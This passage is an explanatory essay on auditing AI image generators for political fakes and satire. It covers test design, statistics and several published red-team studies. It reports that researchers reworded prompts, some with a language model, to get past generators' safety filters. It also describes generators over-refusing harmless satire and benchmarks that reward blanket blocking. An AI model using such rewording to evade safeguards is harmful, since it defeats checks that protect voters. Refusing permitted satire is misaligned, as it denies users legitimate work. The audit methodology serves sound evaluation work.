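Chance is the easiest cause to identify, because anyone can repeat a request. If a model refuses at random half the time, the probability that ten identical requests all get the same answer is about 1 in 500. Consistent refusal is therefore good evidence of a rule or a trained habit.

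A generator can also, by chance, add a real person to a picture when nobody asked for one. Norden told Hendrix that generators often added government seals and actual officials that his team hadn't requested. Checking the prompt for names would not prevent this, even if the official had opted out.

An outsider usually can't distinguish an opt-out from a company's unstated list of people it won't depict, because in both cases the generator consistently refuses requests for that person, however they are worded. The difference matters because an opt-out is the person's choice, while the list is the company's. If a generator won't make a realistic picture of a president, voters have good reason to want to know whether he asked for that.

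The company could tell users, "This person has asked us not to make realistic pictures of them." It shouldn't send this message about private people, who may not want strangers to know they made the request. An office-holder has a much weaker claim to keep the request secret, because it limits what citizens can make.

Deliberate changes are easier to detect if someone has kept earlier results, as Greene and colleagues had. Even then, a new model can give different answers under the same rule. If Grok's next version draws Mamdani correctly, users might think that xAI has removed a restriction, when the model has only learned his face. A company can prevent this confusion by publishing a dated note whenever it changes which people or scenes its generator will show, as Google could have done in one sentence in October 2025.

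## Designing an audit and reading its numbers

An audit of an image generator should count two kinds of error. The generator can make a fake that its rule forbids, and it can refuse or spoil a picture that the rule allows. Most published tests count only the fakes.

### Building the test

Before generating any pictures, the auditor writes down the rule under test and its date, then the right answer to each prompt. The rule can be the company's own or one the auditor thinks is better, such as the sample rule, but mixing the two causes confusion. If Midjourney refuses the toddler president (A), its filter is probably working as the company intended, so a complaint about the refusal is really about the policy.

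The prompts should include allowed satire, allowed historical counterfactuals and forbidden fakes, perhaps 100 of each. Every fake needs a similar allowed prompt, such as an ink drawing of the bribe to go with the cash envelope photograph (B). Otherwise a filter could score well just by blocking the word "bribe". Cheng and colleagues gave the harmless prompts in OVERT harmful counterparts, and found that two of the five systems they tested refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. For example, a request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while a realistic version set in a warehouse produced a picture.

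Paired prompts test whether the generator's response depends on who is in the picture. For example, an auditor can request a cartoon of a senator as a donor's puppet, once with a Republican and once with a Democrat. The pairs should involve many people, because using the same two senators every time would show very little about how the generator treats their parties.

The auditor should make each request at least five times, in new conversations and on accounts with no history, and record the date and the product. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report that on 10 October 2025 they asked OpenAI's video app for "Ukraine's wartime chief", and it made videos resembling Volodymyr Zelensky, whose name it had blocked. Five and six days later, the same prompt failed on several accounts. Someone who tried it only once could have reported either a serious gap or none.

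### Scoring the pictures

Raters should see the pictures in random order, without the prompt, the caption or the generator's name. Mixing in some genuine photographs stops them from assuming everything is fake. Like the automated grader, they first judge whether a stranger would believe the picture, then see the request and judge whether the user got what they asked for. Each picture needs at least three raters with different politics, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed.

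A model can rate many more pictures than people can, but its mistakes carry over into the result. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures, a generator that never fails will appear to fail about 5% of the time.

These are the results of an invented audit:

| | Made as asked | Altered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 allowed satires** | 78 | 14 | 8 |
| **100 allowed counterfactuals** | 70 | 22 | 8 |
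| **100 forbidden fakes** | 6 | 61 | 33 |

The generator made six forbidden fakes and refused 16 allowed pictures. The 36 allowed pictures that it altered need their own column, because they could change the verdict. The generator handled 92% of the satire properly if they count as successes, but 78% if they count as failures. Raters should decide how many of these pictures still made the user's point. They should also check the 61 forbidden fakes that it altered, since a candidate taking a gift box instead of an envelope may still look corrupt.

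Cheng and colleagues found that counting every picture as a success can be misleading. They had a language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities to get them past the filters. The ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 then refused 3% of these prompts, down from 74%. But people who compared the old and new wording judged that only 44% of the prompts had kept their meaning.

### When 8 of 15 people are allowed

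Suppose an auditor asks for 15 public figures at a protest and the generator draws eight of them. That is 53%, and it resembles the Tow Center's test, in which ChatGPT allowed "about half" of fifteen people, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The auditor wants to know what share of all public figures the generator would draw. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for that share, and it works better on small samples than the usual plus-or-minus:

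[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 8/15, *n* is 15 and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The result is 0.526 ± 0.225, or about 30% to 75%, so this test can't show whether the generator refuses most public figures or allows most of them.

Asking for the same 15 people ten times each would show which refusals were due to chance, but the sample would still be only 15 people. The auditor would need around 200 people to get the margin down to about seven percentage points either way. The formula also assumes a random sample. If the auditor picked the 15 because they were in the news, the interval is too narrow, since it leaves out the error from choosing unusual people.

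### When 30 of 200 pairs get different answers

Now suppose that an auditor tests 200 paired prompts, each asking for the same cartoon of a politician from party X and one from party Y. After five attempts at each prompt, the auditor records whichever answer was more common:

| | Party Y: made | Party Y: refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Party X: made** | 130 | 8 |
| **Party X: refused** | 22 | 40 |

The generator gave the same answer for both politicians in 170 pairs. The answers differed in the other 30, with 22 disfavoring party X and eight disfavoring party Y.

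Evidence of bias comes from the direction of the splits, not their number alone. A generator that refused 8% of all prompts at random would still split about 15% of its pairs, or 30 out of 200. If party made no difference, each split would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 22 or more heads in 30 tosses is about 0.8%. Doubling this, because the bias could have run either way, gives the *p*-value of the exact McNemar test, about 0.016.

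So a split this lopsided would be rare if party had no effect. But the gap is modest. The generator refused 31% of the cartoons of party X and 24% of those of party Y, a difference of seven percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly two to twelve. An auditor should report the difference as well as the *p*-value, since even a trivial difference can produce a small *p*-value in a large enough test.

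The result also doesn't show why the generator treated the parties differently, and a single politician could account for it. Suppose the 200 pairs came from 20 pairs of politicians, each in ten scenes, and one politician from party X had joined the opt-out list. All ten of his cartoons might be among the 22 refusals. Without his pairs, the splits are 12 to 8 and the *p*-value rises to about 0.50. The auditor should therefore check whether the result holds when each politician is removed in turn. It would be better still to compare the parties using one score for each pair of politicians.

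Testing many differences at once also makes false positives more likely. An auditor who makes ten independent comparisons, by party, sex, country and so on, has a 40% chance of getting at least one *p*-value below 0.05 even if the generator is fair. The usual remedy is to name one main comparison in advance or to require a smaller *p*-value for each. With ten comparisons, a common correction lowers the threshold to 0.005, so a *p*-value of 0.016 would no longer count as significant.

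The opposite mistake is to treat a nonsignificant result as proof of fairness. With five splits or fewer, this test can't give a *p*-value below 0.05 even if every split goes the same way. OpenAI used the same test to compare its image models. On political prompts it probably had only three unsafe images from the older model and one from the newest, so the test could not have found a significant difference.

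### Tests that look for failures

NewsGuard, which keeps a database of false claims, regularly asks generators to illustrate them. In October 2025 Rubinson and Chomnalez tried 20 recent claims on Sora 2, and it made videos for 16. It made 11 on the first attempt and the other five only after they reworded the prompt, which they did up to twice. The failure rate was therefore 55% for someone who asks once and 80% for someone who persists. Both figures are useful, but comparing the 80% with another company's first-attempt rate would unfairly make Sora look worse.

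The test provides little evidence about real people's likenesses. Because of Sora's consent rule, Rubinson and Chomnalez left out six claims that centred on named officials. The false videos included a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and a toddler in the custody of immigration officers.

Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, and the model illustrated all 30 claims on the first attempt. Nine of the prompts involved public figures. The model sometimes added convincing details that nobody had requested. It showed a real presenter, Nicolle Wallace, when asked for an MSNBC broadcast, and supplied the name of the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel when asked for a post by her.

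The 95% interval is about 58% to 92% for Sora and 89% to 100% for Nano Banana Pro. These intervals are only a rough guide because the claims weren't a random sample of user requests. But 30 out of 30 is strong evidence that, at the time, Google's generator had almost no working safeguard against this kind of request.

NewsGuard found in October 2026 that OpenAI's new generator made false, disparaging pictures of midterm candidates 80% of the time. The precision of that figure depends on the number of prompts. With 20 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would be 58% to 92%, and with 200 it would be 74% to 85%. In either case, a generator that rarely makes such pictures would not reach 80% by chance. The result is worrying, though how worrying depends on how many of the pictures looked like photographs.

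An older test shows how much the choice of prompts can change a result. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 prompts on each of four generators and got election disinformation in 41% of the 160 runs. Half of the prompts asked for compromising pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and half asked for evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation. The rates for candidates below follow from the group's other figures:

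| Generator | Voting prompts | Candidate prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Midjourney** | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| **Microsoft Image Creator** | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| **DreamStudio** | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| **ChatGPT Plus** | 55% | 0% | 28% |
| **All four** | 59% | 24% | 41% |

Image Creator was the worst of the four on voting but tied for the best on candidates. Someone who tested only likenesses could have accurately reported that it never failed.

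The group's scoring was careful in some ways. At least two of three researchers had to agree that a picture looked realistic, and at least two that it could mislead people. But requiring realism meant that clumsy pictures counted as safe. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, yet its failure rate was fairly low because many of its pictures contained obvious errors. A better model with the same safeguards would have had a higher failure rate. ChatGPT Plus made no realistic pictures from the original prompts, so its 28% failure rate came entirely from prompts that the researchers had reworded to get past its safeguards.

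None of these tests included a cartoon that the generator ought to make. They can show that a generator makes fakes, but a company could do well on all of them by blocking every politician's name.

### How 80% and less than 1% can both be right

NewsGuard's 80% and OpenAI's own 0.35% for unsafe pictures on political prompts could both be right, because the two organizations may have measured different things.

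OpenAI and NewsGuard used different prompts. OpenAI wrote prompts to break its policies in every category it tracks. It describes them as a fixed set, so it can improve its filters against the same prompts it uses to test them. NewsGuard's prompts were about false claims concerning real candidates. A filter can classify an image of a false claim as harmless, for example if it shows a candidate shaking hands with someone she never met.

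OpenAI and NewsGuard probably also defined harm differently. OpenAI counts pictures that an automated grader flags as breaking its policy, while NewsGuard counts pictures that advance a false claim. OpenAI says it has moved from checking whether a picture matches a forbidden category to judging the real risk of harm. This may well be an improvement, but it gives the grader more room to pass a picture. An ink drawing of a bribe that never happened could count as a failure for NewsGuard and a success for OpenAI.

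An invented example shows how large the gap can become. Suppose 100 users ask for pictures that disparage candidates with false claims. The generator refuses 20 requests, answers 60 with cartoons and answers 20 with photorealistic images. The company's grader decides that one of the photorealistic images breaks the policy.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
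| **Any picture that repeats the false claim** | 80 | 100 requests | 80% |
| **Only photographs** | 20 | 100 requests | 20% |
| **Only what the company's grader flags** | 1 | 100 requests | 1% |
| **The same one picture, among everything users make** | 1 | 100,000 requests | 0.001% |

All four rates describe the same pictures. Under the sample rule, 20% is the best measure, since the rule allows most drawings but not photographs that could mislead voters. The 80% rate would count every cartoon as a failure, even from a generator that followed the rule perfectly. The 1% rate depends on whether the grader was right about the other 19 photographs, and an outsider would want to check that judgment.

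The last row shows why the denominator matters. A company can make almost any failure rate look tiny by dividing by everything its users make, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI instead divides by its test prompts, and warns that they don't represent ordinary use. But even a test designed to provoke failures can give a small number. In the thinking mode of Images 2.0, the pictures that escaped the filters were under 1% of all test images but 12.5% of the bad ones.

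An outside test is better evidence than a company's own figure of what a determined person can get. The company's figure is more useful for checking whether a new version lets more through than the last one, provided the prompts and the grader stay the same. Ahmed and Doyle's outside tests also allow some comparison over time, because they repeated their spring tests in October. Neither kind of test shows how many fakes reach voters.

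### What the benchmarks reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare many models. Its labels define what counts as good behaviour, and some labels are bad for satire.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the dataset that treats caricatures and even official portraits of political leaders as risky, scores a model by its "risk ratio", the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures contains the supposed risk. On political figures, the early model Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 91% and the more capable Stable Diffusion 3 scored 97%. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* presents the general pattern as evidence that stronger models are riskier. For political figures, though, much of the increase may just be due to the newer model being better at drawing a president.

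The benchmark also treats removing politicians from a model as a defence. One method of erasing them cut the older model's score from 91% to 20%, which counts as a large improvement in safety. Filtering prompts with a list of politicians' names taken from those prompts did even better, catching 99.8% of the ones about political figures. Such a list can't distinguish the toddler president from the cash envelope, but the benchmark's scoring doesn't depend on that distinction.

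Suppose a benchmark contains 100 forbidden fakes and 100 allowed cartoons of politicians, and labels all 200 as unsafe. One generator blocks every politician, while another makes 5 of the fakes and 95 of the cartoons.

| | Blocks every politician | Tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Fakes made** | 0 | 5 |
| **Cartoons made** | 0 | 95 |
| **"Unsafe" rate on the benchmark** | 0% | 50% |
| **Wrong answers under the sample rule** | 100 | 10 |

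A company that trained its model to do well on this benchmark would choose the worse generator. A benchmark can fairly measure whether a filter blocks political caricature if it reports the result as "political caricatures made". Calling the result "risk" gives companies with other policies a reason to reduce that number.

OVERT is much closer to what an audit of satire needs, because it measures refusals of harmless prompts as well as responses to harmful ones. But it hardly tests satire of real people. The published examples in its individual privacy category are requests for things like James Bond's driving record. Cheng and colleagues also kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, had tended to refuse. This makes the set good for finding over-refusal, but the refusal rates it produces don't show how often ordinary users get refused.

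A third benchmark, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), measures whether generators can produce famous people, characters and logos at all. It tested 14 models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts, 414 of them about celebrities. Some prompts named the celebrity and others only described them. Of the five categories, celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate on average, but by far the fewest recognisable pictures.

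Given 56 prompts for Daniel Craig, the models refused seven and made a recognisable Craig for 19. For the other 30, they made a picture in which the detector recognised nobody. Counting only refusals would suggest that his likeness was available 88% of the time, when the true figure was nearer 34%. The gap arose partly because the descriptions were vague. Many men are tall and lean, with short dark hair and blue eyes. The researchers also suggest that companies may have removed celebrities from the training data or changed their faces in the finished pictures.

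Wording had a large effect too. Google's Nano Banana refused 39% of short descriptions of unnamed celebrities, but only 4% of lists of keywords describing them. An auditor who used only one of these styles would have got a very different impression of Google's policy.

These results depend on an automated detector that classified only about 68% of images correctly when the researchers tested it. It also counted any depiction of a celebrity, "full, partial, stylized, altered", so a caricature and a convincing fake photograph scored the same. This is reasonable for a study of intellectual property, but a low score for celebrities could mean that the generator protects them well, draws them poorly or blocks many harmless cartoons.

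### What only the company can publish

When a generator refuses a request, an outsider usually can't see which safeguard was responsible. Hoag and colleagues found that the companies' error codes identified refusals only as "content moderation." The prompt may have contained a name on a list, a model may have judged the request risky, or the system may have made the picture and then blocked it, and each cause needs a different repair.

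Outsiders also can't see what ordinary users ask for, so they can't calculate how often the rule affects them. A company could fill most of these gaps without revealing anyone's prompts:

| What to publish | What it would show |
|---|---|
| **Refusals and altered pictures, counted separately at each stage** | Which safeguard blocks satire |
| **Results for allowed satire beside those for forbidden fakes** | Whether better safety came from refusing more jokes |
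| **Results for paired prompts, including the number of splits each way** | Whether the rule affects one party or sex more |
| **The number of office-holders who have opted out** | Whether opt-outs could explain uneven refusals |
| **How often people agree with the automated grader about satire** | How far to trust a failure rate below 1% |
| **A dated list of changes to the model, the filters and the rule** | Whether two audits tested the same system |

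The most valuable addition would be a regular check of real refusals. Suppose a company receives a million requests for pictures of real people in a month and refuses 20,000. Reviewers look at 400 of these refusals, chosen at random, and find 60 mistakes. That is an error rate of 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, or about 3,000 mistaken refusals that month.

The company should publish its rate of wrongful refusals for satire separately from its overall rate, even though reviewers will sometimes disagree about what counts as satire. An overall rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 wrongful refusals in the million requests. If only 10,000 of those requests were satire, and most of the mistakes fell on them, the company would be wrongly refusing more than one satirical request in seven.

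Companies may object, with some reason, that publishing their test prompts would teach people how to get round the filters. A company could also train its model on the published prompts until the score was meaningless. A sensible compromise is to publish a random fifth of the prompts with the pictures they produced, and have an independent auditor hold the rest and replace some of them each year.
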